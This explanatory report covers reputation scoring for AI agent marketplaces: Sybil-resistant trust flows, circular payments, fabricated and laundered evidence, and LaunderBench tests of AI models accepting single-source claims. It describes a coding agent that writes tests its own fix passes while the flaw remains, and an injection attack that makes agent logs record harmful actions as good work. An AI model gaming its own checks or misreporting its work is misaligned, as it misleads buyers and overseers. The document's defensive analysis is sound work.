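### How maximum flow limits a score

Maximum flow instead scores sellers by starting from each buyer's own dealings. It treats trust like water in a network of pipes, where each pipe's capacity is how much one participant trusts another. A seller's score is the most water that can reach it from the buyer through all routes combined.

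Suppose a buyer has $10 of trust in Ann and $5 in Ben. Ann has $4 of trust in a seller called Sam, and Ben has $8. The route through Ann can carry $4, her limit for Sam, and the route through Ben can carry $5, the buyer's limit for Ben, so Sam's score is 9. If Sam creates a thousand identities that claim a million dollars of trust in one another, his score is still 9, because their claims don't raise the limits set by the buyer, Ann and Ben.

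The narrow pipes form a cut, a set of links whose removal would separate the buyer from the seller. The maximum flow equals the lowest total capacity of any cut. In this example, the lowest-capacity cut consists of the link from Ann to Sam, with a capacity of 4, and the link from the buyer to Ben, with a capacity of 5.

Sam can't raise his own score with Sybils, but he can lower someone else's. Suppose Tess has $5 of trust from Ann and $7 from Sam, which gives her a score of 12. If Sam withdraws his trust, her score falls to 5 and he moves ahead of her. Loiseau lists a rule called PathRank that prevents both kinds of manipulation. It ranks each participant by the shortest single path from the buyer, where more trust makes a step shorter. Sam can lengthen Tess's shortest path only if it runs through him, and in that case she already ranks below him. The drawback is that a second or third independent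 recommendation adds nothing unless it offers a shorter path.

Another weakness of maximum flow is that it limits each identity's score separately. If Sam gives each of a hundred new identities $9 of trust, they each have a score of 9, and a buyer willing to risk $9 on each could lose $900. *MeritRank* (2022) examines several scores that earlier work had described as tolerant of Sybils, including maximum flow, and finds them all vulnerable.

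*Bazaar*, by Post, Shah and Mislove, presents a way to limit the total. Their system for online marketplaces weights the link between two users by the value of their successful deals, and flags a purchase if the maximum flow from buyer to seller is less than the price. When a purchase goes ahead, the system puts trust equal to the price on hold along the route until the buyer reports the outcome. A second purchase couldn't use trust already backing the first, so Sam's identities would have to share the same $9.

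Such a rule could prevent large losses. Post and colleagues mention an eBay user who created 260 accounts, invented positive feedback and stole more than $717,000 from over 5,000 people. They also ran their system on 90 days of records from eBay's UK site, covering more than 8 million auctions. It would have flagged over £164,000 worth of auctions that later received negative feedback, and it rarely flagged purchases between honest users. But a young agent market has far fewer connections than a large auction marketplace, where buyers tend to return and share many trading partners.

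### Anduin: following the buyer's own payments

Ramji and colleagues at the payment company Circle designed Anduin to rank sellers using only existing x402 payments, without ratings or deposits. Anduin starts with the sellers a buyer has already paid, finds other buyers who have paid them, and then looks at which new sellers those buyers have paid. Evidence passes along these payment links, and the total paid on each link sets its capacity.

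Suppose the buyer has paid a known seller $4. Customer X has paid $8 to that seller and $8 to the new one, and customer Y has paid $1 to each. Anduin has three rules for scoring the new seller:

- Under the maximum-flow rule, X and Y share the buyer's $4, so the new seller scores 4.
- Under the sum rule, each customer can use the full $4 separately. X adds 4 and Y adds 1, for a score of 5.
- Under the amplified rule, the $4 counts once for each shared customer, which makes a pool of $8 that either can use. X's payments are large enough to use all of it, so the score is 8.

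The sum and amplified rules distinguish between sellers better than the maximum-flow rule does. Under the maximum-flow rule, every seller with enough shared customers gets the same maximum score, which equals the buyer's own past spending. As a result, 78% of buyers in the tests saw ties.

#### What an attacker has to pay

To promote a new seller, an attacker needs fake customers who have paid the sellers that the buyer already uses. The attacker recovers what the fake customers pay its own seller, minus fees, but not what they pay the buyer's existing sellers. Ramji and colleagues prove that under all three rules, the attacker's score can't exceed the amount it has paid those existing sellers, however many identities it creates.

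The proof assumes that the attacker owns none of the sellers the buyer already uses. If it owned the known seller in the example, the fake customers' payments to that seller would also return to the attacker. Under the sum rule, each fake customer could raise the new seller's score by as much as 4 for two transaction fees, or about 3.4 cents at the average fee in the study. Only the maximum-flow rule would still limit the score, to 4. An attacker could become a known seller by selling the buyer something cheap and delivering it honestly.

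The proof also assumes that no honest customer of the known sellers has ever paid the attacker's seller. This assumption matters most for the amplified rule. Suppose X is an honest customer who has paid both sellers, and Y is a fake customer. Without Y, the new seller's amplified score is 4. If Y pays just one cent to each seller, this adds a second $4 to the pool. X's payments can use that $4, so the score rises from 4 to 8, nearly double the sum-rule score. Under the sum rule, Y would add only one cent. The proven limit therefore doesn't cover the amplified scores of sellers that serve some real customers before they cheat.

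#### Accuracy and cost in the x402 data

Ramji and colleagues tested the rules on their 66 million payments, which 162,882 buyers made to 50,390 sellers. They calculated scores from the 90 days up to 21 June 2026 and checked whether the next new seller each buyer paid was the top-ranked one. Only 813 buyers qualified for the test, because the others either made no purchase in the following 30 days or paid no new seller that already had at least two customers. For the attack, they added a seller with no customers and calculated the lowest cost of making it the top recommendation for all 813 buyers, who had spent $41,331 in total.

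| Rule | Correct first choice | Cost of attack | Share of buyers' spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total payments received (usage ranking) | 3.7% | $217,539 | 526% |
| Shared customers' spending at the new seller | 12.1% | $0.02 | 0% |
| Number of shared customers (co-user counting) | 23.2% | $358 | 0.9% |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | 11.3% |
| Sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | 10.5% |
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | 20.0% |

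The amplified rule's best reported accuracy among the main weightings was 23.6%, using the logarithm of payments to reduce the influence of a few large ones. Usage ranking reached only 3.7%, and an average buyer had 381 sellers to choose from. Counting shared customers was about as accurate as the amplified rule, but Anduin's advantage is that the attack costs 23 times as much. Getting into the top 25 under usage ranking cost only $310. Usage ranking looks safe in the table only because an attacker would have to pay about 12.8 million transaction fees to reach first place.

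The accuracy figures reflect which sellers buyers chose, not whether the buyers were satisfied. Anduin counts a payment as support even if the buyer got nothing useful for it. Just over half of buyer–seller pairs had only one payment between them, so many of these buyers may have been disappointed and left. Counting the days on which a buyer paid a seller should reduce this problem, and it raised the amplified rule's accuracy to 25.5%. It would also force an attacker to wait, though Ramji and colleagues could not convert that delay into dollars.

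The 20% figure applies to an attack on all 813 buyers, but an attacker can choose a better target. The largest buyer had spent $12,612 in 90 days, and becoming its top recommendation cost $291, or 2.3% of that amount. Under co-user counting, it would have cost $1.86. The attacker's real cost may be lower if it can use or resell the services it buys from honest sellers. A buyer who considers 25 recommendations instead of one is also easier to reach, because an attacker could enter the top 25 for all 813 buyers for $554.

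### AgentValve: limiting the loss

Anduin helps a buyer choose a seller but doesn't limit what the buyer spends. Zhang and colleagues' AgentValve determines whether a payment may go ahead. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, and the system allows a payment only if the routes of trust from buyer to seller have enough unused capacity for the whole amount.

Suppose honest agents have only two links to agents controlled by an attacker, each with a capacity of $10. All payments to the attacker's agents need capacity on these links, so honest agents can have at most $20 at risk at any one time. The attacker can create more identities or give them $1,000 of trust in one another, but the limit stays at $20. Zhang and colleagues call this cut-bounded exposure:

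honest agents' possible loss ≤ total capacity of links from honest agents to the attacker's agents

#### Reserving and releasing trust

As in Bazaar, the limit holds only if two payments can't rely on the same capacity. AgentValve's program on the blockchain checks the route, transfers the money and reserves the capacity in a single transaction. If a buyer pays $5 through one intermediary, for example, the program reserves $5 on both links. What happens next depends on the buyer's feedback:

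- Positive feedback releases the $5 and creates $5 of direct trust from the buyer to the seller.
- Neutral feedback releases the $5 but creates no new trust.
- Negative feedback permanently removes the $5 from every link on the route.

If the buyer gives no feedback before a deadline, anyone can ask the program to treat the result as neutral. Repeat purchases become cheaper to process because a satisfied buyer soon has enough direct trust to pay without an intermediary.

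A malicious buyer can also abuse negative feedback by sending payments through honest agents and then complaining falsely, which uses up trust that honest buyers need. To form links to those agents, it must first pay honest sellers and give them positive feedback. The program limits each route to H links, so each dollar paid to honest agents can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of trust between them, or $5 if the limit is six links. This bound is based on gross payments, so the attack costs less if a seller refunds the attacker.

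#### Test results

Zhang and colleagues built a graph of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. They treated five parts of the graph as malicious, one at a time, and attached up to 10,000 Sybils to each. The money at risk grew in proportion to the number of Sybils under two ordinary rules, which based spending limits on the amount of positive feedback or on reported sales, but it didn't grow under AgentValve. Since the links from honest agents stayed the same, this result mainly confirms that the software enforces the bound.

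The bound also blocks many honest payments. With up to eight routes per payment and up to ten links per route, AgentValve could carry only 50% of the sampled requests. For 44% of requests, the graph lacked the capacity under any settings. On artificial graphs of 8,192 agents that each trusted six others, 99% of requests succeeded with just two routes of up to ten links. No one knows whether the real market will become that well connected.

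Approving a simple payment with AgentValve on Ethereum cost between $0.04 and $0.21, and longer routes cost more. The average x402 payment is $0.09 and the median is $0.01, so the check could cost several times as much as the purchase. AgentValve makes more sense for payments of tens or hundreds of dollars, unless a cheaper blockchain greatly reduces the fee.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that the bound limits losses at one moment, not over time. If buyers discover a fraud only after the deadline, the program has already treated their silence as neutral feedback and released the capacity. An attacker with a $20 limit could then steal another $20 in the next round. A longer deadline gives buyers more time to notice but keeps honest agents' capacity locked up. Positive feedback from buyers who haven't yet noticed a problem also raises the attacker's limit.

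### What newcomers and first-time buyers pay

A score that ignores endorsements from strangers ignores the honest ones too. Kamvar and colleagues found that if every peer downloaded from the most trusted source, one peer would eventually handle nearly all downloads of the files it had. So they chose sources at random, with probability proportional to each source's score, and reserved a 10% chance for peers with a score of zero. This lets an honest newcomer build a record, but it gives the same chance to a cheat who returns under a new name.

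Anduin gives a new seller no score until one of the buyer's fellow customers pays it. A seller with a better service could therefore remain unscored for buyers whose fellow customers never try new sellers. Even in the test, which left out sellers with fewer than two customers, 9.3% of buyers next paid a seller that Anduin couldn't have recommended.

A buyer without past payments gets no recommendations. Ramji and colleagues suggest that it start with a list of approved sellers, and a single payment is enough to produce the first scores. But if the list includes one of the attacker's sellers, every buyer that starts with that seller breaks the assumption behind Anduin's security proof. Only 3,656 of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day period bought anything in the following 30 days, so many buyers may also leave before their history becomes useful.

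AgentValve relies on trusted roots, which are agents that its designers assume to be honest and give an initial supply of trust to hand out. A new seller can pay a non-refundable fee of, say, $10 to get $10 of trust from a root. If victims complain in time, fraud is unprofitable at first, because a seller that steals $10 only recovers its fee. An honest seller pays the same fee before it has any customers. A root can also limit how much trust it hands out automatically, and newcomers who arrive after that limit is reached have to find another way in.

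A new buyer can make its first payment through a root without paying an entry fee, but only to a seller that the root trusts. A new seller's competitor could exploit this by posing as a new buyer, paying the seller $10 and complaining. The seller would keep the $10 but lose all the trust that its entry fee had bought.

### Paying reviewers to tell the truth

Limiting fake reviewers doesn't give honest ones a reason to report. A registry could pay for feedback, but it usually can't check whether a customer was satisfied. It could reward customers who agree with one another, but then a customer who had a bad experience with a popular agent would earn more by praising it. Peer prediction tries to avoid this by paying each customer according to how well their report predicts another customer's.

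Loiseau gives an example in which an agent is equally likely to be good or poor. A good agent satisfies 85% of customers and a poor one satisfies 45%. A customer who was satisfied should expect the next one to be satisfied with probability 71%. For a dissatisfied customer, the figure is 54%. The registry knows these probabilities, so it can work out the prediction implied by each report. It then pays the natural logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to what the other customer actually reported:

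| Customer's report | Other customer reports satisfied | Other customer reports dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| Dissatisfied | −0.62 | −0.77 |

A dissatisfied customer still expects the other customer to be satisfied 54% of the time, so a simple reward for agreement would encourage them to lie. Under peer prediction, falsely reporting satisfaction earns them −0.76 on average and telling the truth earns −0.69, so telling the truth is an equilibrium. The registry can add a fixed amount to every score so that nobody has to pay, because only the difference between scores affects the incentive.

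Always reporting satisfaction is also an equilibrium. It earns each customer −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone tells the truth. Loiseau considers this outcome less likely, which may be true of customers who don't know each other. But a principal with twenty fake reviewers can easily arrange it, and the registry would then pay the principal extra for praising its own agent. Prost notes that peer prediction assumes raters don't collude.

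The method also needs at least two reviewers and reliable estimates of how often good and poor agents satisfy their customers. In ERC-8004, 92% of rated identities have only one reviewer, and many agents are too new for anyone to estimate those rates. A registry could compare only reviewers from different funding groups, but a principal that funded its addresses separately would still collect the payments.

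## Fabricating evidence and hiding its origin

A principal who expects buyers to ask for more than ratings can also fabricate receipts, task logs, test results, customer references or audit reports. Relying parties have good reason to trust such evidence more than bare ratings, because it describes events that either happened or didn't, while a rating of 95 is an opinion that nobody can prove false. Some scoring rules, such as Anduin's, ignore ratings and count only payments.

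Agents also produce much of the evidence about their own work. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that writes a fix for a security flaw and then writes tests that the fix passes. The test results are genuine, but they cover only the behaviour the agent chose to test, so the flaw may remain. This can mislead a buyer even if nobody intended to deceive. The risk is greatest when the party that benefits from a conclusion also produces or selects the evidence for it.

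### Four steps from invention to reliance

Suppose a principal owns a bookkeeping agent that has never had a customer. A false record of its work could reach a buyer in four steps:

1. **Making it.** The principal writes a log in which the agent balances the accounts of 400 companies without an error.
2. **Getting it into a record.** From another address, the principal gives the agent a rating of 100 in ERC-8004 and links the rating to the log. The registry accepts the link without checking the log.
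3. **Relaying it.** A comparison website uses an AI model to summarise the registry, and the model writes that the agent has completed 400 jobs without an error. A second website copies the sentence. Neither mentions where the log came from.
4. **Relying on it.** A buyer's agent finds both websites, treats them as two sources and hands over its client's accounts.

Evidence laundering means passing false evidence through a step that hides its origin and makes it look more reliable. Here, the two websites are that step, though their operators may not know it. A buyer who read only the websites, and not the original log, would not see that an unknown address had supplied the log, and so would have no reason to ask who owned that address.

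The term is recent and its meaning isn't settled. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) uses it for a false record with a valid signature. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) studies "source-dependence citation laundering", in which several pages repeat one weak source and a reader mistakes them for independent confirmation. It notes that other researchers use "citation laundering" for a claim that is stronger than the passage it cites. Halborn, a security company, describes "prompt injection reputation laundering", in which hidden instructions cause an agent's task logs to record harmful actions as good work. That is closer to fabrication, since it changes the record's content instead of hiding its origin.

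Some of these attacks are still conjecture. Li and Xia's paper reports no experiment, and Halborn gives no example of the attack it describes. Other researchers have measured circular payments on a live network and tested in the laboratory whether AI models mistake copies for confirmation. Neither kind of study traces a false record to a buyer's loss.

### A valid signature on a false statement

Li and Xia consider agents that work across company boundaries, such as a customer's agent that asks a supplier's system to do something. The software running the agent keeps a signed log. An attacker who controls that software can sign a record of something that never happened, leave out an inconvenient event, or show different accounts to different companies. The signature is valid in every case, because the right key produced it and nobody has changed the record since.

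*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) separates what common technical checks can establish from what people may read into them. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and the code changes if anyone edits the file. An anchor is a copy of that code stored outside the owner's control, such as on a blockchain.

| Check | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hash | The file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash | Whether the contents are true |
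| Valid signature | The holder of a certain key signed the record | Whether the signer had the authority to act |
| External anchor | The record existed by a certain time | Whether the owner left out other records |

The bookkeeping agent's invented log could pass all three checks if its principal signed and anchored it before showing it to anyone.

More signatures don't necessarily help. Li and Xia point out that colluding signers can produce records that are consistent with one another but false. In a registry where one principal can own any number of addresses, the signers may all be the same principal.

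A false record is easiest to notice when someone else has recorded the same event. In one of Li and Xia's scenarios, a customer's software signs a statement that it blocked an action, while the supplier's system records that the action took effect. An investigator can tell from the conflict that something is wrong, but not which record is false. If the supplier had kept no record, the customer's signed statement would have looked sound.

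### Declared proofs in ERC-8004

ERC-8004 lets reviewers support a rating with a proof of payment or a link to a task, but very few do. Xiong and colleagues checked whether the reviewers who did were less likely to be in the groups they had flagged as Sybils:

| Evidence declared | Records | From flagged reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum: payment proof | 2 | 2 (100%) |
| Ethereum: task link | 38 | 38 (100%) |
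| Ethereum: neither | 3,018 | 1,225 (40.6%) |
| Base: payment proof | 770 | 713 (92.6%) |
| Base: task link | 43 | 43 (100%) |
| Base: neither | 121,970 | 112,921 (92.6%) |

No record on BNB Smart Chain declared either kind of evidence. On Base, records with a payment proof were as likely to come from flagged reviewers as records without one. On Ethereum, all 40 records with any declared evidence came from flagged reviewers, but one small group could have written them all, so this result may reflect only a single operator's habits.

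The table doesn't show that any of the proofs are false. Flagged reviewers share a source of first funds, which suggests coordination but doesn't prove it. Most of the payments declared on Base did take place. Of the 770 proofs, 669 contain a one-time number that identifies a particular x402 payment, and 668 of those payments went to a single escrow account that holds customers' money for every job on a marketplace called the Agent Commerce Protocol. If the marketplace also supplied its customers' first funds, honest customers could be among those flagged.

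These payments can't show which agent earned the money. A deposit into the shared escrow account carries no job number. The escrow later pays an address that the agent uses on the marketplace, and Xiong and colleagues found no overlap between those addresses and the wallets that agents declare in ERC-8004. A reviewer could therefore attach a real payment for one agent's work to a rating of another agent, and the registry would accept it.

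### Real payments that go in a circle

A principal can also create a genuine payment by paying itself. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for such payments among 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, made on Base between September 2025 and June 2026.

The usual signs of fake trading are of little use here because honest agents also pay automatically, at regular intervals and in small identical amounts. Shared funding can be innocent too, as it can among reviewers. Ling and colleagues therefore checked where the money ended up. A company that manages wallets for many users' agents may fill them all from one account, but in ordinary trade the seller doesn't send the money back to that account.

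They sorted the payments into three groups:

| | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: an address paid itself, or the money never left a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: payer and recipient belonged to the same linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed: the money left any group they could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Almost all the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times. All three stopped within the same two seconds on 28 November 2025. In four closed groups, buyers' wallets paid a central address, which returned the money to the group. The four central addresses moved about $779,000 in total, none of which reached anyone outside the groups.

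The internal payments are harder to judge. In the largest such group, one account gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. The wallets then made 31.6 million payments to a central address, which sent 98% of the $415,765 it received back to the first account. Because a little money did leave the group, Ling and colleagues didn't count these payments as fictitious. They also don't claim that each linked group has a single owner. Some internal payments could be a platform's bookkeeping for real customers whose purchases don't appear on the blockchain.

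The sender of a circular payment usually doesn't pay the network fee, because a service called a facilitator submits x402 payments to the blockchain and covers the fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $355,583, or about a quarter of a cent each. This weakens one estimate of the cost of attacking payment-based scores. The $217,539 needed to top the usage ranking in the Anduin tests was nearly all transaction fees, so a principal whose facilitator paid those fees could top the ranking for far less, at least until the facilitator noticed.

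The study shows large-scale self-dealing, but it doesn't show that anyone did it to improve an agent's reputation. The operators may have been collecting rewards for activity, testing software or trying to make the payment network look busy. Whatever the motive, each payment left a valid entry on the blockchain. A buyer who looked up a single payment couldn't tell it from a purchase by an independent customer unless the same address had sent and received it.

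### One source that looks like several

LaunderBench tests whether AI models notice that several web pages all depend on one weak source. In one scenario, several pages date a fictional place called Veramoor to 1204, but the claim goes back to an anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. A model that counts pages will report that many sources agree.

Jiao and colleagues created 100 such scenarios in 20 subject areas, using invented names and facts so that models couldn't answer from memory. Claude Opus drafted the scenarios. Software and GPT-5.5 then checked them and rejected about 40% of the first drafts. Each scenario gave the model five pages in one of three arrangements. In a chain, each page cited the next until the last cited the weak source. In a star, every page cited the weak source directly. In fake corroboration, two chains that looked separate led to the same source.

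In 96 matching comparison scenarios, at least two independent original records supported the same claim. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each answer presented the claim as an established fact, and stronger judges agreed with about 98% of its decisions.

Of the twelve models, GPT-4o-mini presented 96 of the 100 weak claims as fact, while GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 presented none. The five most careful models still accepted between 79% and 100% of the well-supported claims, so they weren't just refusing to commit. The chain was generally the most deceptive arrangement, which suggests an attacker doesn't need the more elaborate fake corroboration.

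But an attacker would be unlikely to plant a source that admits to guessing. In another test, which was closer to a real attack, Jiao and colleagues wrote all the pages in the same neutral style and changed only two citations, so that the pages shared an origin in one version and had two independent origins in the other. A model that followed the citations should have accepted the claim more often when the origins were independent.

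| Model | Weak claims accepted, original test | Neutral pages, shared origin | Neutral pages, independent origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70 | 72 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 89 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 53 | 76 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 98 | 98 |
| o3 | 5 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 68 | 75 |
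| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 4 | 93 |

Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus relied heavily on the citations. Haiku and Sonnet had done well in the original test because they responded to the doubtful wording of the weak source. Without that wording, they accepted more than half of the claims with a shared origin. Opus accepted none of those, but it also rejected half of the claims that had independent support.

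Some models fail because they can't work out who learned what from whom. In a separate test, a witness to an event told someone about it, who told someone else, and so on for up to six steps. The models had to say whether each person had seen the event, heard about it from a witness or heard about it from someone further down the chain. Four models made no mistakes, but GPT-4o-mini labelled 41 of 60 passed-on reports as first-hand, even with the whole chain written out.

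Other failures happen after the model has the information. In 30 of the weak-source scenarios, Jiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a complete map of which page cited which, and it still presented 22 of the claims as fact. When they told it what kind of source each claim had, it presented none of them as fact.

These results may overstate how capable the models that did well are, because every page in LaunderBench shows which other pages it cites. Websites that copy a claim often don't name a source, and Jiao and colleagues didn't test that case. The scenarios are also synthetic, so they can't show how often such copying misleads agents on the real web. Newer models may do better than the ones tested.

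### When a summary drops the source

In many AI systems, one model reads the sources and another answers from its summary. Jiao and colleagues tested four OpenAI models in this arrangement. Each model judged whether a claim's source was weak or circular and also wrote a summary. The same model then answered from the summary alone.

| Model | Weak claims it recognised | Accepted from its summary alone | Accepted with its own label attached |
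|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 |

GPT-4o recognised nearly every weak source when asked directly, but its summaries didn't convey the weakness clearly enough, and three quarters of the final answers presented the claim as fact. Attaching GPT-4o's own one-word judgement solved most of the problem. With labels from Claude Opus, which recognised all 100 weak claims, all four models accepted every well-supported claim and none of the weak ones.

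The models trusted wrong labels just as much. Jiao and colleagues had a deliberately weak model label the claims. It marked 41 of the weak claims as independently supported, and the answering models accepted 39 to 41 of these. An attacker on a reputation system would therefore benefit from forging a label such as "verified by two sources", because the models that read it would likely accept the claim without further persuasion.

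False evidence can also affect an agent's decisions after the source is discredited. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how information gains authority as an agent reuses it, for instance when a tool's output goes into a summary and the summary later becomes a rule. A buyer's agent that read the bookkeeping log might store the conclusion that the supplier is reliable. If someone later exposed the log as a fake, the agent could keep hiring the supplier because of a rule that no longer mentions the log. Chen and colleagues found little research on finding and correcting such stored conclusions.

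### Publishing only the best result

A principal can also mislead buyers using only true evidence, by running many private tests and publishing the best result. Suppose an agent completes 70% of the tasks it attempts, and its principal tests it on 100 randomly chosen tasks. The score will usually land a few points above or below 70. If the principal repeats the test and publishes only the highest score, it can expect roughly

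published score = p + z × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true success rate, n is the number of tasks and z depends on the number of tests. The square root measures how much a single score varies by chance, which is about 4.6 percentage points here. For two tests, z is 0.56 and the expected score is about 73%. For ten, z is 1.54 and the score is 77%. For 27, z is 2.0 and the score is 79%. The agent is no better than before, and every result is real.

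Longer tests reduce the gain. With 1,000 tasks per test, the best of ten would be only about two points too high.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena, which publicly ranks AI models by visitors' votes, allowed this kind of selection. Companies could test several unreleased versions of a model under made-up names and publish only the score of the one they chose. Between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option.

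Testing several versions of a model and releasing the best is ordinary product development, and part of the gain in score is real because some versions are better than others. To isolate the part due to luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the effect of testing more versions, but their reported results conflict. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking.

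In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena promised improvements after discussions with the researchers but disputed some of their findings. It said that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between them is ordinary statistical noise. It also said that any developer could submit as many private versions as it liked, as long as LMArena had the capacity to test them.

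The reply is right about the noise. A lead of 17 points means winning only about 52% of comparisons, by Chatbot Arena's formula. But a developer who publishes the best of several scores exploits that noise, so pointing it out doesn't answer the objection. And an offer open to everyone still favours developers with many versions to submit.

The ranking, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules for unreleased models. Under its policy, updated on 30 April (Arena, 2026), such a model's score is preliminary until the model is publicly released. The developer has to give Arena access to the model for at least 30 days and promise publicly that everyone will be able to use it within two weeks of the score's publication. If the developer withdraws access early, Arena removes the model from the ranking. These conditions make it harder to advertise a score for a model that nobody can use, but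 they don't by themselves stop a developer from picking the luckiest of several private results. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting how many versions a developer could test at once, for example to three.

In ERC-8004, a principal could get the same advantage without any private tests. It could register 27 identical agents, let each serve 100 real customers and advertise only the one with the best ratings. If 70% of customers were satisfied on average, that agent would probably show a satisfaction rate of about 79%. A search for fake reviewers would find nothing, because every rating would be honest. The other 26 agents' ratings would be in the registry, but a buyer would have no reason to look at them if the principal had registered each agent from a separate address.

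## Checking that evidence records a real event

An invented record can carry a valid signature, so a relying party has to know which property of the evidence each check covers. Four properties matter:

- **Authenticity:** the record comes from the party named as its source.
- **Integrity:** nobody has changed the record since that party issued it.
- **Completeness:** no relevant records are missing, including unfavourable ones.
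- **Truth:** the event happened as the record describes.

A record can have some of these properties and lack the others. As Li and Xia point out, integrity does not establish completeness. The bookkeeping agent's invented log of 400 clients was authentic and intact but false. If an agent really balanced the accounts of 400 companies but ruined those of 30 others, and published only its successes, its log would be authentic, intact and true but incomplete.

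Most technical checks establish that evidence is authentic and has not been altered. Checking that it is also complete and true usually depends on who else recorded the event and whether that party had a reason to lie.

### Matching a rating to a payment

Xiong and colleagues recommend that ERC-8004 require every rating to refer to an interaction that others can verify, such as a settled x402 payment. If that is too strict at first, they would have the registry count ratings with and without such evidence separately. Software that matches ratings to payments would have to check four things:

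1. The payment settled before the reviewer submitted the rating.
2. The reviewer's address authorised the payment.
3. The money went to the address that the rated agent was using for payments at the time.
4. No earlier rating has used the same payment as its proof.

The second check is easy to get wrong because the facilitator submits the transaction, so its address appears as the sender. The software has to look for the address that signed the authorisation instead. The third check fails when several agents share a wallet or when the money goes through a shared escrow account.

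The blockchain also doesn't label a transfer as an x402 purchase. Ling and colleagues found that $772 million in transfers on Base left the same kind of authorisation record as x402 payments, but only $44 million of this passed through known x402 facilitators. A matching program that accepted every transfer with such a record would count many payments that weren't for web services.

A successful match proves that the reviewer's address paid the agent's address. It doesn't show whether the agent delivered anything or whether the rating is fair. It helps a little in judging how complete the ratings are, because anyone can compare the number of payers with the number of raters, and five glowing ratings mean less if 500 other customers paid and left no rating.

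Matching reviewers to payments would exclude those who never paid, but it doesn't prevent self-dealing. Suppose a principal sends $1 to a second address, which buys a $1 job from the principal's agent. The agent then sends the dollar back. After a hundred rounds, the agent has $100 in recorded sales and a hundred valid payment proofs, and the principal still has its dollar. The largest linked group on Base lost only $6,917 over 31.6 million payments, or about 0.02 cents per payment.

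Charging for each payment makes this more expensive. The largest facilitator introduced such a charge on 1 January 2026, and Ling and colleagues estimate that daily x402 payments then fell by about 684,000, the largest lasting drop in their data. Several large groups were winding down in the same weeks, so the charge may not be the only cause. The charge also makes every honest one-cent purchase more expensive.

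### Receipts and who holds the keys

A signed receipt protects the party relying on it only from people who don't control the signing key. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) addresses language models that claim to have run a search or read an email when they haven't. In its proposed system, the software that carries out the model's requests signs a receipt for each one. The model has no access to the key, so it can't produce a receipt for a search that never happened.

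But the principal runs that software and can sign anything it likes. The system also signs and checks receipts with the same secret key, so a customer has to either trust the principal's check or hold a key that could be used to forge receipts.

A second signature can come from another party. In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the agent signs a record of its action, and a service that enforces the rules then signs the record together with the agent's signature and the service's decision. Neither side can later change the record without invalidating the service's signature. But two signatures prove only that the holders of two keys approved the same text, so colluding parties can sign a false record.

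*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol, Sello, that gives the signing key to the service receiving the agent's request. Suppose the bookkeeping agent enters an invoice in a client's accounting software. The company running that software would sign a receipt with the time, the result, and hashes of what the agent sent and got back. It would encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner could read it, then post it to a public log. A principal who controlled only the agent couldn't forge the receipt.

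The principal could still set up its own accounting service. Sello checks a receipt against a list of services and their keys, but a listed service could be dishonest or owned by the principal. Figuera's partial answer is to look for receipts from several services. A real bookkeeping job might involve a bank, an accounting company and an email provider, so a fabricator would need false receipts from all three. Figuera describes this as an extra layer of defence and doesn't claim it is a guarantee.

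Sello is also designed to let owners check on their own agents, whereas a reputation system has to inform buyers. Only the owner can decrypt the receipts, and an owner has a reason to hide its agent's failures from buyers. It could, for example, decrypt and show 400 favourable receipts and withhold 30 unfavourable ones.

Computing requirements are unlikely to prevent adoption. Creating a 467-byte receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop with a simulated log, excluding the delay of posting to a real log. The greater obstacle is that services have no reason to issue receipts for other people's agents. Figuera put adoption in 2026 at zero.

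### Public logs and missing records

An append-only log makes it hard to alter a record after publication. The log's software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, called the root, covers the whole log. Any change to an old record changes the root. To prove that a log of a million records contains a particular one, the operator needs to supply only about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

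A dishonest operator could show different people different versions of the log. To prevent this, independent witnesses check and sign each root. If the operator obtains signatures on two different roots for a log of the same length, the signed roots prove that it presented conflicting versions.

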